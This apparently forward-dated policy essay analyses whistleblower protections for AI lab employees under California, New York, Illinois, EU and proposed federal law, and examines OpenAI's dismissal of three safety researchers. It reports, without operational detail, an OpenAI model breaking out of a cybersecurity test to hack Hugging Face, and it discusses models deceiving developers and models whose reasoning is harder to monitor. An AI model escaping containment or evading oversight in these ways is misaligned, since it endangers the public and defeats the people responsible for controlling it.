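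The recipient also has to understand the report. Before the October hearing, Menin invited lab employees to come forward "either on the record or confidentially" (Chen, 2026, *NYC Council hearing to put AI risks in the spotlight*). The council can hold hearings and issue subpoenas, but inspecting AI models is not part of its regular work. An employee who sent it a confidential test result would rely on city officials to recognise a danger that the lab's own researchers disagree about.

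## What whistleblower law now covers for AI staff

Suppose an evaluator who tests new models at a frontier lab has good reason to believe that one may break out of its test environment and reach computers outside the company. Nothing has gone wrong yet, and the evaluator can't point to a broken law. A manager dismisses the concern, and the evaluator tells a public authority. Whether the lab may then fire the evaluator depends mostly on where they work, and sometimes on which authority they told.

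In *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*, Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026) imagine an employee who warned the government before the Hugging Face hack, when an OpenAI model got out of a cybersecurity test. They conclude that it is unclear whether American law would have protected that employee.

### California's SB 53

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), which the governor signed that September, applies to companies that have trained, or started training, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations. It bars these companies from retaliating against a "covered employee" who has reasonable cause to believe that the company's activities pose a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety resulting from a catastrophic risk. The employee does not have to identify a broken law.

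A covered employee is one "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". The evaluator probably qualifies, but an engineer who maintains the test environment and notices the same weakness might not.

A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The model must also do one of three things: give expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carry out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evade the control of its developer or user. A breakout could meet the last condition, but the evaluator also needs reasonable cause to believe that the breakout could cause harm on that scale. Nobody has reported such harm from the Hugging Face breakout, so an evaluator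 who predicted only that event would probably not have met the threshold.

The evaluator may have an easier route, because SB 53 also protects covered employees who report violations of the act itself. The act requires developers with annual revenue above $500 million to publish a safety framework and comply with it. If the lab has promised in its framework to contain models during testing, ignoring the evaluator's warning might violate the act. Before SB 53, as Bommasani and colleagues observed, a lab could ignore its own safety policy without breaking any law.

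This route is also open to staff who are not covered employees. California's general whistleblower statute protects any employee with reasonable cause to believe they are reporting a violation of law, and SB 53 preserves that right. But LawAI's *How to design AI whistleblower legislation* points out that the general statute does not protect reports of serious risks that break no law. Protection for most employees at a Californian lab therefore depends partly on how much the company chose to promise in its framework, since a vague framework gives them less to report.

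The evaluator's protection also depends on who receives the report. SB 53 protects reports to the state attorney general, a federal authority, the employee's superiors, and covered colleagues with power to investigate or correct the problem. It does not list state legislators, city councils or journalists. It also leaves out California's Office of Emergency Services, even though that office receives incident reports from companies and must accept them from the public. An evaluator could reasonably report to this office and end up with weaker protection.

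Large developers must give covered employees an anonymous internal channel for reporting dangers. Employees who use it need only believe in good faith that the danger exists, and the company must update them every month on its investigation. Directors and officers must see the reports at least quarterly, except any that accuse them. The "Right to Warn" letter proposed a channel that would reach regulators and an independent organisation, but the law requires neither.

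If the lab fires the evaluator, SB 53 applies the same employee-favouring burden of proof as nuclear law. A court can order temporary relief while the case continues, and an appeal does not suspend that order. When deciding whether to grant relief, the court must consider whether the firing would deter other employees from speaking up. The lab may also have to pay the evaluator's legal fees.

### How late amendments narrowed SB 53

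Winshell (2025) reports in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* that late amendments to California's AI bill narrowed who qualifies for protection and weakened safeguards that critics had wanted. The Assembly amended the bill on 5 September 2025, and the governor signed it on 29 September. An Assembly committee warned in its analysis that some advocates might not have had time to update their positions on amendments printed late the week before.

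The final text protects "employees", so it leaves out contractors and outside testers, and it does not mention former employees. OnLabor's *The Fight to Protect AI Whistleblowers* calls the act a step in the right direction but argues that it protects too few people and too few kinds of disclosure. Luskin (2025), in *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections*, makes a similar criticism but credits the act with protecting internal reports and making companies tell staff about their rights.

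A narrow definition covers safety staff, who are the people most likely to have solid evidence, and it makes trade secrets easier to protect because fewer people may take confidential material outside a company. But people often notice dangers outside their own job. In NSPE's Case 89-7, an engineer inspecting a building's structure learned that its wiring was dangerous. The definition also gives the lab some control over who is protected, because the lab decides whose job includes managing risk.

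### New York and Illinois

New York's general whistleblower law, Section 740 of the Labor Law, already covers AI evaluators. It protects workers who report a practice they reasonably believe is illegal or poses "a substantial and specific danger to the public health or safety". Since 2022 it has covered former employees and independent contractors as well as current staff. Workers can report to a supervisor or a public body, which includes legislators, regulators and the police.

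Before going to a public body, workers must usually make a good-faith effort to tell a supervisor and allow a reasonable opportunity to fix the problem. They can sometimes skip this step, such as when the danger is imminent and serious. The evaluator has already told a manager, who dismissed the concern, so New York law would probably protect the report even if the evaluator does not predict 50 casualties.

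New York's RAISE Act, which the governor signed in December 2025, regulates frontier developers from 1 January 2027. It has no whistleblower clause, but it may help staff indirectly, because it gives companies new legal duties and section 740 protects employees who report breaches of those duties.

Illinois protects the evaluator similarly. Its Whistleblower Act requires only a good-faith belief that a practice poses a substantial and specific danger, and it covers reports to government agencies. Most states protect only reports of illegality. Illinois has been an exception since January 2025, although Sayidali and colleagues name New York as the only one. The state's 2026 frontier AI law adds obligations for developers, but the evaluator can rely on the older act even if the lab has met all of them.

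A lab's staff in Manhattan or Chicago may therefore have better protection than colleagues in San Francisco who work on the same model. Many of the leading labs are based in California, so the weaker rules probably apply to more people.

### The European Union

The EU's Whistleblower Directive of 2019 protects people who report breaches of certain EU laws. Since 2 August 2026 those laws have included the AI Act. Employees, former employees, job applicants, contractors, suppliers' staff, shareholders and volunteers can all qualify, which is a wider group than any of the American statutes covers.

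The directive protects reports of reasonable suspicions about breaches that are "very likely to occur", and about conduct that defeats the purpose of the rules, but not reports of danger as such. The AI Act requires providers of the most powerful general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks, and the evaluator could argue that ignoring a likely breakout breaches that duty. The lab could reply that the Act exempts research, testing and development before a model reaches the market. If a court agreed, the law might not cover a breakout from an internal test, and the evaluator would have to rely on having reasonably believed that it did.

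If the directive does apply, it gives the evaluator strong protection. The evaluator may go to the authorities without first using an internal channel. If the lab then fires the evaluator, it must prove that it had another reason. The evaluator may also go public if the authorities fail to act in time or the danger to the public is imminent or manifest. No American law described here offers comparable protection for going public.

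The European AI Office, which supervises general-purpose models, opened an online reporting tool in November 2025. People can report anonymously in any official EU language and receive replies through the tool. An evaluator in California could use it too, but couldn't expect an American court to apply the EU's whistleblower directive if the lab retaliated. Google DeepMind's London staff are also outside the EU, but British law protects some reports that a person's health or safety is likely to be endangered.

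### Federal law today

The United States has no general federal whistleblower law for the private sector. Employees of listed companies may have protection under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, but only for reports of shareholder fraud, securities fraud or breaches of SEC rules, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Needs Whistleblowers to Expose Problems as Technology Grows*. The evaluator could use the Act only by connecting the breakout risk to something the company had told investors.

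Federal law also protects employees of government contractors who report certain problems, including a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety. If the lab sells its models to the government, this law might already protect the evaluator for telling a member of Congress or an agency's inspector general. A court might still require some connection between the danger and the government's contract. *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act Suggestions & Policy Analysis* (Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues, 2026) cites the law as a model for AI legislation. Newsroom America lists a Senate bill to expand contractors' whistleblower protections among the measures on the House floor schedule for 30 November 2026.

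### Senator Grassley's bill

The U.S. Senate's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025), introduced by Senator Chuck Grassley with two other Republicans and three Democrats, would give AI workers in every state the same protection. It would cover current and former employees and independent contractors. They could report a violation of federal law, a security lapse that might let someone steal advanced AI, or a "failure to appropriately respond to a substantial and specific danger" to public safety, public health or national security.

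They could take the report to their superiors, a regulator, a law enforcement agency, the attorney general or any member of Congress. They would only need to reasonably believe that they were reporting one of these problems. The evaluator's case fits well, since the manager has dismissed a warning about a specific model.

LawAI considers the protection for reports of danger the bill's most important feature, because it would apply even when no law has been broken. Sayidali and colleagues add that federal employees have worked under the "substantial and specific" standard for decades, and that courts have not taken it to require a catastrophe. The bill would therefore cover many dangers below SB 53's threshold of 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage. A company could reasonably object that "substantial" is less predictable than a number, but evaluators can rarely estimate casualties from a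 worrying test result.

A worker who suffered retaliation would first complain to the Department of Labor and could seek a jury trial in federal court if the department did not decide within 180 days. Remedies would include reinstatement, double back pay with interest, and legal costs. An employer could not use a contract to waive these rights or to require private arbitration first.

The table shows how the evaluator would fare under each law. It uses "probably" and "possibly" because courts have had little chance to apply these rules to AI.

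| Law | Does it protect the evaluator? | What the answer depends on |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Probably | The evaluator's job, the scale of the feared harm or a breach of the act, and the authority they tell |
| California's general statute | Only if the evaluator reasonably believes the lab broke a law | Whether ignoring the warning looks like a breach of the lab's published framework |
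| New York Labor Law, section 740 | Probably | A reasonable belief in a substantial and specific danger, usually after telling a supervisor |
| Illinois Whistleblower Act | Probably | A good-faith belief in a substantial and specific danger |
| EU Whistleblower Directive | Possibly | Whether the AI Act applies to the test |
| Existing federal law | Usually not | A link to investors or to a government contract |
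| Grassley's bill, if enacted | Probably | A reasonable belief that the lab failed to respond appropriately to the danger |

### What critics want Congress to change

Gitau and colleagues, who work with AIWI and the Center for AI Risk Management & Alignment, support the bill but object to the words "failure to appropriately respond". They argue that whistleblowers would have to establish both a danger and an inadequate response, which no comparable federal statute requires. Suppose the manager had ordered one more quick test instead of dismissing the evaluator. The lab could then claim that it had responded appropriately and that the evaluator had no protection. The burden is lighter than Gitau and colleagues suggest, since the whistleblower would need only a reasonable belief that the response was inadequate. But removing the words would weaken the bill little and avoid years of argument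 over what they mean.

The critics also want the bill to cover violations of state AI laws. As drafted, it protects an employee who reports a breach of federal law but not one who reports that a lab has violated SB 53, unless the violation is also a failure to respond to a serious danger.

Many people who test frontier models do not work for the labs. An evaluator at an independent organisation may get access to an unreleased model through an unpaid partnership, and the bill defines an employer as someone who pays the worker. The lab couldn't fire this evaluator, but it could cut off their access or pressure the organisation to do so. Gitau and colleagues want the bill to protect anyone who has access to a non-public AI system under a written agreement.

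They support this with the history of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act. Two senators who wrote its whistleblower provision protested that the Department of Labor had dismissed more than 1,000 of the first 1,600 cases, many because the employee worked for a listed company's private subsidiary. Congress amended the law in 2010 to cover subsidiaries, and in 2014 the Supreme Court held that it also protected contractors' employees, but these changes came too late for many people whose cases had already failed.

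The bill would also stop a lab from using a confidentiality agreement against a worker who had made a protected report, but it would not penalise the lab for asking people to sign one. Sayidali and colleagues cite a 2026 report by the Government Accountability Office, which found that sweeping agreements deter people even when they are unenforceable, because employees do not know that. They propose copying SEC Rule 21F-17, which makes imposing such an agreement a violation in itself. California's SB 53 already goes further than the federal bill by forbidding frontier developers to enter into contracts that prevent covered employees from making protected reports.

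The bill may also fail to compensate AI staff for all they can lose. Suppose the evaluator earns $300,000 in salary and $700,000 in equity each year, and spends a year out of work after an unlawful firing. Double back pay would be $600,000 if it counted only salary, but $2 million if it included equity. The bill does not mention equity, and Gitau and colleagues consider the case law on unvested shares unsettled. Sayidali and colleagues want the bill to prohibit taking back equity as retaliation, which would have covered the threat in OpenAI's old exit papers.

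Employees would still find it difficult to prove why they were fired. Sayidali and colleagues describe a senior safety executive whom OpenAI fired in January, weeks after she objected to a product launch and raised concerns about child safety. OpenAI said that the firing was unrelated to her concerns and accused her of sexual discrimination against a male employee, which she denies. Gitau and colleagues propose that courts presume retaliation when an employer punishes someone within 90 days of a report, unless the employer can show otherwise. This would help genuine whistleblowers, but an employee who expected to be fired for poor work could also file a report to gain 90 days of stronger protection.

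Gitau and colleagues also want fines of up to 1% of a company's worldwide revenue for each violation. A company with revenue of $5 billion could be fined up to $50 million, far more than most retaliation cases would otherwise cost it. Their other proposals include protecting workers' visas and letting staff go public when other channels have failed, would be futile or could not prevent an imminent danger.

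### Where the federal proposals stand

Grassley's bill has been with the Senate's labour committee since May 2025. It will lapse if it does not pass before the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027.

The best chance for Grassley's bill this year was probably the annual defence bill, which Congress nearly always passes. On 24 June 2026, Grassley and Senator Chris Coons submitted amendment 6115 to the defence bill (Congressional Record, 2026). Sayidali and colleagues say the amendment's protections are nearly identical to those in Grassley's own bill. The Senate ordered the amendment "to lie on the table", meaning senators could take it up later but had not debated it. In mid-October, Cooper and Burke (2026), in *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization*, were still comparing a defence bill passed by the full House with one passed only by a Senate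 committee. There is no public sign so far that either bill includes the amendment.

The U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026), a discussion draft by Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, combines rules for frontier developers with a section against retaliation. According to Tech Policy Press' *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026), it would also override, for three years, state laws that specifically regulate AI model development, including the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois, but would leave laws of general application in place. New York's section 740 and the Illinois Whistleblower Act should therefore survive, but the protection for covered employees in California's SB 53 might not. If it didn't, Californian staff would be better off only if the federal section protected them more than SB 53 does.

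Several narrower bills followed. They are among dozens of AI bills that members have introduced in both chambers, according to Bullis (2026) in *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch*. The FRONTIER Act, introduced in July, took its provisions on audits and transparency reports from the Obernolte and Trahan draft, according to Baeza Garcia (2026) in *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require government approval before a company released an advanced model, and the SAFE AI Act, another discussion draft, would put government evaluators inside AI companies. None of the three was law on 4 December 2026, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026).

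Public accounts of these three bills focus on powers over companies and don't make clear whether any of the bills would protect staff who report a danger. Even without such protection, the bills could help the evaluator by creating a federal regulator able to understand the report. Under the SAFE AI Act, some evaluators might also work for the government. If they were federal employees, the existing federal Whistleblower Protection Act would cover them when they reported a substantial and specific danger.

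### What 30 earlier cases suggest

A law may be of little use to whistleblowers if it protects disclosures to the wrong recipients or protects against the wrong kind of loss. Beri and Baker's random sample of 30 notable cases offers some evidence on both.

Half of the 30 whistleblowers first reported inside their organisation, but at least 25 eventually reported to someone outside it. So an internal channel like the one SB 53 requires would have been only the first step for many of them.

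At least 13 people suffered career harm, but at most nine lost their jobs unjustly, so reinstatement would not have helped at least four of them. Grassley's bill would also forbid demotion, harassment and blacklisting, even after a person has left, though these are harder to prove than a firing.

These cases do not fairly represent all whistleblowers, because a person whose manager quietly fixed the problem is unlikely to become well known. The study is therefore better evidence about what happens when internal reporting fails than about how often it fails. Even if the cases were representative, the true share of whistleblowers whose last report went outside their organization could be anywhere from about two thirds to more than nine tenths.

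### What companies must report

SB 53 protects evaluators from retaliation and, in a separate chapter, requires labs to report incidents. A frontier developer must tell the Office of Emergency Services about a "critical safety incident" within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer has 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation from a large developer that fails to report, but that penalty does not apply to retaliation against employees.

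These duties would not have required the lab to report the evaluator's concern, because nothing had happened yet. SB 53 treats loss of control as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or bodily injury. A model that deceives its developer to get around controls can also qualify, but only if the deception substantially increases catastrophic risk and happens outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour. A lab could argue that a breakout that injured nobody met neither definition. The stricter Obernolte and Trahan draft counts any loss of control of a frontier model and any failure of its safeguards.

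Even without an incident, SB 53 requires large developers to send the state summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from models they use internally, normally every three months. The evaluator's concern might reach the state this way, but only if the lab included it in an assessment, and the manager who dismissed it might leave it out. Both the summaries and employees' reports are exempt from California's public records law. From January 2027 the attorney general must publish an annual anonymised account of employees' reports, which should give the first official evidence of whether staff are using the law.

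Other laws set different deadlines. New York's RAISE Act will give developers 72 hours to report a safety incident. The EU's AI Act requires providers of the most powerful models to report serious incidents to the AI Office "without undue delay". Tech Policy Press reports that the federal draft would impose penalties of up to $1 million per violation per day for failing to report incidents to federal regulators.

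### No duty for the individual

An evaluator who saw that a model was likely to break out and told nobody would not violate SB 53, section 740, the Illinois Whistleblower Act, the EU directive or Grassley's bill. SB 53 requires developers to notify covered employees of their "rights and responsibilities" under its whistleblower section, but the section gives employees only rights.

The duties to report incidents fall on the company, but they depend on someone inside it speaking up. California's SB 53 gives a developer 15 days to report an incident after discovering it, so an employee who kept a breakout secret could delay the report without violating the act. Nuclear law addresses this problem by requiring companies to set up procedures for informing directors and officers of defects, which they must personally report. SB 53 requires a large developer to describe how it identifies and responds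 to incidents, but doesn't name an executive who must pass the information on. A lab could make reporting part of every employee's job and discipline people who kept quiet, but it could also change that rule or choose not to enforce it.

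## OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers in October 2026

At the start of October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three members of its safety staff, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, saying they had mishandled sensitive information. All three dispute this, and Korbak and Balesni say OpenAI told them the problem was their contact with outside safety organisations. If so, they lost their jobs for talking to evaluators the company had invited in, a kind of contact that whistleblower laws barely address.

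### From the promise of access to the dismissals

After OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face in July, the company let researchers from two AI safety organisations, METR and Redwood Research, examine its internal records of the attack. Korbak was METR's technical contact at OpenAI, and Balesni also worked on the investigation. METR published a detailed report in late August. Its authors called the investigation "brief", according to NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026), and many people in AI safety wanted evaluators to have more access.

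On 12 September Sam Altman said that giving independent evaluators "employee-like access" was "a great idea". At the end of the month Greg Brockman signed a White House accord in which AI companies agreed, among other things, to work with an outside auditor or evaluator. Koch et al. (2026) point out in *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* that the dismissals followed two days later. They argue that OpenAI promised to share information with evaluators and then reportedly fired people for doing so.

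The timing looks bad, but it does not show that OpenAI broke its promise. A company can give evaluators access and still decide which employees may share which documents with them. But if METR's staff could open a file themselves, an employee who described it to them did little harm. The public does not know how much METR could see when the conversations took place.

### The two accounts

On 8 October the three researchers, Korbak, Wang and Balesni, published *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, a letter to the bodies that oversee safety at OpenAI, including its Safety and Security Committee. The table combines the letter with their social media posts.

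| Researcher | Reason the researcher says OpenAI gave | The researcher's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Korbak | The way he communicated with METR | Talking to METR was his job, and he tried to follow the policies as they then stood |
| Balesni | Speaking too much to outside safety organisations | He kept his managers informed, removed sensitive details and never shared the company's intellectual property |
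| Wang | Opening an executive's email | She had access for recruiting, had asked IT to remove it, opened the email by accident and reported this within minutes |

OpenAI replied on 9 October that "a thorough investigation found they violated clear policies on handling sensitive information", as CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"* (2026) reported. The company said the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). It also released an internal memo in which an unnamed research leader wrote, "We do not terminate employees for raising concerns."

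The two sides disagree most directly about whether the policies were clear. The researchers say that the Hugging Face investigation was unprecedented and that OpenAI was writing its rules as it went along. OpenAI could largely settle this by publishing the relevant policies with their dates, without revealing anything the three had shared.

OpenAI has also been vague about whether the firings were connected to METR. It told Fortune that it had found a pattern of misconduct, but did not link the firings to METR or the hack (Forlini, 2026, *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*). In NPR's paraphrase, OpenAI said the mishandling "went beyond" the researchers' work with an outside evaluation group, which suggests that this work was at least part of the problem. Korbak says OpenAI gave him its reason only verbally and did not tell him what he had said to METR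 that was wrong.

Some OpenAI staff apparently suspected the three of leaking to *The Information*, which reported on 1 September that a technique behind the company's Astra model had raised security concerns. The researchers deny it and say the article damaged their efforts to get AI companies to agree on limits for models that are hard to monitor. They also mention another rumour, about a shared board-level memo, which they say OpenAI never raised with them.

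### What has emerged since

OpenAI reportedly dismissed the researchers after checking their personal phones and finding that they had turned on disappearing messages in Signal chats with Ryan Greenblatt, then at Redwood Research. Constantin (2026) describes this in *OpenAI whistleblowers and 'a slew of cybersecurity incidents'*, while discussing a letter that twenty House Democrats sent to Altman on 29 October.

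The use of disappearing messages is weak evidence of a leak. A person leaking secrets would have reason to use them, but so would a careful person discussing security problems on a phone that might be stolen. They also make the dispute harder to resolve, because deleted messages can't show whether the researchers revealed a secret. The phone checks may lead other employees to conclude that a private conversation with an outside researcher may not stay private.

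The House Democrats, led by Greg Casar, asked what the three had shared, with whom, and why it was a fireable offence. They also asked whether OpenAI had fired anyone else for raising safety concerns, and wanted Altman to promise not to fire whistleblowers who share safety information. They set a deadline of 13 November, but a company does not have to answer a letter from individual members of Congress. No reply from OpenAI appears to be public, and there is no public sign that any of the three has sued. METR declined to comment to NPR. It may have little to gain from taking sides, since it needs the labs' permission to examine their models.

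OpenAI says it agrees with the three recommendations in the researchers' letter: to keep its commitment to outside evaluators, to keep its models monitorable, and to let safety staff talk openly with outside researchers. As part of the third, the researchers also asked the company to set out how employees may work with outside safety organisations. OpenAI does not seem to have published such rules, which would be better evidence of its agreement than a statement.

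### Is talking to an evaluator whistleblowing?

Nobody has reported that any of the three went to a regulator. METR and Redwood are outside OpenAI, but neither is a public authority or a newspaper, and OpenAI had given them access. OpenAI has confidentiality and publication terms for its outside testers, so telling a tester something does not necessarily make it public. But those terms may not have covered private Signal chats.

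California law probably does not treat a conversation with METR as a protected disclosure, even if the employee describes a serious danger. SB 53 protects reports to certain public authorities, to superiors and to colleagues who can deal with the problem, and METR is none of these. The state's general whistleblower statute has a similar gap. Senator Grassley's bill also leaves private evaluators off its list of recipients, so it would not solve the problem.

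The researchers might do better by relying on what they told OpenAI itself. Korbak had studied why the reasoning that Astra models write out as they work was harder to monitor. Balesni says he talked with board members and senior executives about commitments to keep models monitorable. If either of them worked in California and told a superior that this loss of monitoring created a catastrophic risk, SB 53 might protect that report. He would then have to argue that OpenAI fired him for the internal warning and used his outside contacts as an excuse. Balesni has come close to saying so. ABC News reported that he wrote that OpenAI dismissed the researchers for putting safety ahead of its "near-term interests". But a court would need evidence of a specific report about a specific danger, not just of the researchers' general priorities.

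Legislators could add evaluators to the list of protected recipients. The "Right to Warn" letter proposed a similar channel to an independent organisation with relevant expertise, and METR fits that description. But labs mostly admit evaluators voluntarily. If anything an employee told an evaluator became a protected disclosure, a lab that wanted to protect its secrets would have a reason to admit fewer of them. Protecting only reports of serious danger would reduce that problem, and so would requiring labs to admit evaluators.

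### What an engineering ethics board would ask

NSPE's Board of Ethical Review would probably start by establishing what OpenAI had allowed Korbak to share and whether he shared more than that. NSPE's code lets engineers share an employer's confidential information with the employer's consent, so if OpenAI had told Korbak to discuss certain records with METR, discussing them did not breach the code.

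If he did go further, the Board would ask whether the public was in danger. It has put public safety ahead of confidentiality several times, but in those cases an engineer knew of a hazard that the client or employer was not fixing. Korbak and colleagues warn in their letter that frontier models are becoming harder to monitor, but their defence is that they were doing authorised work, not that they told METR about a danger because OpenAI refused to deal with it.

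The House Democrats' term "apparent whistleblowers" fits the three researchers awkwardly. The stronger their evidence that OpenAI approved their outside contacts, the less those contacts look like whistleblowing. An employer can still treat people unfairly by firing them for doing what it asked, but whistleblower law was not written for that situation.

In Wang's case, an ethics board would want to know whether she opened the executive's email deliberately and what she did with it. If her account is accurate, she promptly reported her own mistake, and firing her for it seems harsh.

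In their letter, the House Democrats also cited a *New York Times* report that two OpenAI employees told executives months before the Hugging Face hack that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. Executives reportedly replied that the tests had to move fast so that the models could ship on time. This resembles the NSPE cases in which engineers' judgments were overruled, and an engineer bound by the NSPE code would then have had to consider whom else to tell. Constantin does not identify the two employees.

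### Aschenbrenner and the safety executive

OpenAI had faced similar accusations before. In April 2024 it fired Leopold Aschenbrenner, who worked on controlling future superintelligent AI, and Pavel Izmailov, who had also spent time on safety. The Decoder's *OpenAI fires two AI safety researchers for alleged leaks* described Aschenbrenner as an ally of Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist, who had joined the failed attempt to remove Altman in November 2023. OpenAI fired the two for alleged leaks after an internal investigation, but Silicon UK reported that it was unclear what they were accused of leaking.

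Aschenbrenner gave his version in a June interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. He said he had written a memo arguing that OpenAI's security was too weak to stop foreign spies from stealing its secrets. After a security incident, he sent it to some board members, and the company gave him a formal warning for that. He said the leak was a document about preparing for advanced AI, which he had shared with three outside researchers for feedback after removing what he considered sensitive. He also said OpenAI told him the security memo was the reason it was firing him rather than warning him again. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI #8*, presents these details as Aschenbrenner's account. OpenAI said his concerns had not led to his departure and disputed his description of its security.

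Much of this resembles Balesni's account more than two years later. Both men worked on safety, shared material with outside researchers, and say they removed the sensitive parts first and that such sharing was normal at OpenAI. If they are right, OpenAI should have been able to write a clear rule after the first dispute. But if OpenAI did write one, Balesni had more reason than Aschenbrenner to know what he could share.

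The other dispute concerns the safety executive whom OpenAI fired in January 2026 and accused of sex discrimination. She called the accusation "absolutely false". She had opposed the launch of erotica in ChatGPT, according to KFGO's *At OpenAI, alarm bells came from three different employees this week*, which cites *The Wall Street Journal*.

### Why retaliation is so hard to prove

An employee who sues for retaliation usually has to show that the law protected the report and that the report contributed to the punishment. Aschenbrenner might have struggled to show the first even if OpenAI had accepted his whole account. In 2024 California protected reports of illegal conduct, and weak security against foreign spies was not obviously illegal. The safety executive might have had a similar problem, because erotica for adults is generally lawful. Her concerns about child safety, however, could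 have involved a possible breach of the law.

The second step depends on why managers acted, and they may have had more than one reason. SB 53 and California's general statute make this step easier for employees by using the same burden of proof as nuclear law. If Aschenbrenner's report had been protected, he would have had to show only that it contributed to his dismissal, without disproving the alleged leak. A witness or a note confirming his account of what OpenAI told him about the memo might have been enough to shift the burden of proof to the company.

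Few employees have evidence this direct, so courts often look at timing and at how the employer treated other people. If 40 OpenAI researchers had used disappearing messages with outside evaluators, and the company had fired only the three who had complained about monitoring, that would be good evidence of retaliation. If it had fired everyone it caught, its explanation would be much more believable. The company holds nearly all the records needed to tell these situations apart, and employees usually see them only after suing.

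Timing can also mislead. The executive lost her job within weeks of objecting to a launch, but a colleague might have complained about her before she objected. If he did, OpenAI's explanation is more plausible, though the company could still have used the complaint as a pretext. Employers also have to take discrimination complaints seriously, including those against people who have raised safety concerns.

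Wang writes that the three "were not the first to be pushed out of OpenAI under suspicious circumstances". This pattern is a good reason for outsiders to investigate, but it is weaker evidence of motive than it looks, because safety staff handle unusually sensitive information and talk to outside researchers more than most of their colleagues do. Even if OpenAI enforced its information rules fairly, safety staff would probably often be among those accused of breaking them. Wang coined the term "pacing", which the organisers of the July petition for slower AI development adopted. That might have annoyed executives, but 394 OpenAI employees signed the petition, and nobody has reported that the company punished them for it.

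Written reasons for dismissal would help in cases like these. Korbak says OpenAI gave him none, and the company's public explanation has stayed general enough to cover many kinds of conduct. If a lab had to state on the day of a dismissal which rule the employee broke and how, the employee could answer the charge, and the lab would find it harder to substitute a better reason later.

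## Could a professional duty to warn work inside a frontier lab?

Computing already has written duties to warn, although they do not seem to have been central to the recent disputes at OpenAI. The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), the world's largest society for computing professionals, last revised its code of ethics in 2018. Under the code, members have an "obligation to report any signs of system risks that might result in harm", and may have to blow the whistle if their leaders do not act. The code also says members should assess the situation carefully before reporting, because misguided reports can do harm.

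The 1999 *Software Engineering Code of Ethics and Professional Practice*, which ACM wrote with the IEEE Computer Society, is firmer. It requires software engineers to tell "appropriate persons or authorities" about any actual or potential danger they reasonably believe software poses to users, the public or the environment. It also forbids their managers to punish anyone for expressing ethical concerns about a project. IEEE's own code requires members to "disclose promptly factors that might endanger the public or the environment".

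On paper, these clauses reach further than NSPE's overruled-judgment rule, because a lab researcher would not have to be overruled by a manager first. The clauses are just as vague about who should receive the warning, and members have fewer rulings to guide them. ACM's ethics committee provides case studies and a blog called "Ask an Ethicist", according to the booklet ACM publishes with its code.

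### Codes without licences

Kremer explains in *Social, Ethical and Professional Issues* that professional bodies traditionally relied on both a code of ethics and a review board to deter bad conduct. ACM can expel a member who breaks its code, but nobody needs to belong to ACM, or hold any licence, to build an AI model. Many labs hire physicists, who may never have read a computing code of ethics.

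The United States tried to license software engineers. Ten licensing boards wrote letters supporting a national exam, according to C+S Engineer's *NCEES approves new P.E. exam in software engineering*. NSPE, two IEEE bodies and the Texas board developed the exam, according to NSPE's *NCEES Ends Software Engineering PE Exam* (2018). NCEES counted only 81 candidates in five sittings from 2013, and ended the exam after April 2019.

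Most software engineers could do the same work without a licence, so the exam offered them few new powers and exposed them to new professional risks. These numbers therefore do not show that software engineers were indifferent to safety. ACM had opposed licensing them in 1999, calling it premature.

A code might still influence people it cannot punish, if reading it changes what they think they should do. McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill (2018) tested this in *Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?* with 63 software engineering students and 105 professional developers. Each participant imagined joining a company as a lead developer and then faced 11 dilemmas, including one based on the Volkswagen scandal, in which software cheated pollution tests. For each dilemma, they could choose one of two actions or say they were unsure. About half, chosen at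 random, learned that the company's culture was based on the ACM code and saw a short version of it. The rest learned only that the company had strong ethical standards.

The code made no statistically significant difference to any of the 11 decisions, for either students or professionals. Only 51 of the professionals were familiar with ACM before the study, and 39 of those knew it had a code.

This is weaker evidence against a duty to warn than it may seem. In the dilemma about a responsibility to report, 74% of the people who saw the code chose the first answer, compared with 62% of those who did not. The published table does not identify which answer meant reporting. A gap of that size could easily be chance, but the study was too small to rule out a modest effect. The researchers also told both groups that the company cared about ethics, so the study tested only what the code's text added.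 Most importantly, nobody faced a penalty for choosing badly. The study suggests that a lab would achieve little by circulating a code, but it does not show what an enforceable duty would do.

In a more encouraging side result, none of the nineteen students who mentioned the Volkswagen scandal afterwards had been willing to write software that cheats a test. The other students were significantly more willing. Perhaps real cases persuade people better than principles do, though students who follow the news may differ in other ways.

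### Preventing harm or avoiding complicity

Without enforcement, employees must decide for themselves whether to speak, and philosophers disagree about when they have a duty to. De George treats whistleblowing as a way to prevent harm. He therefore argues that employees are obliged to go public, rather than merely permitted to, only if they have evidence that would convince an impartial observer and a good chance of success. That chance must also be worth the risk they are taking.

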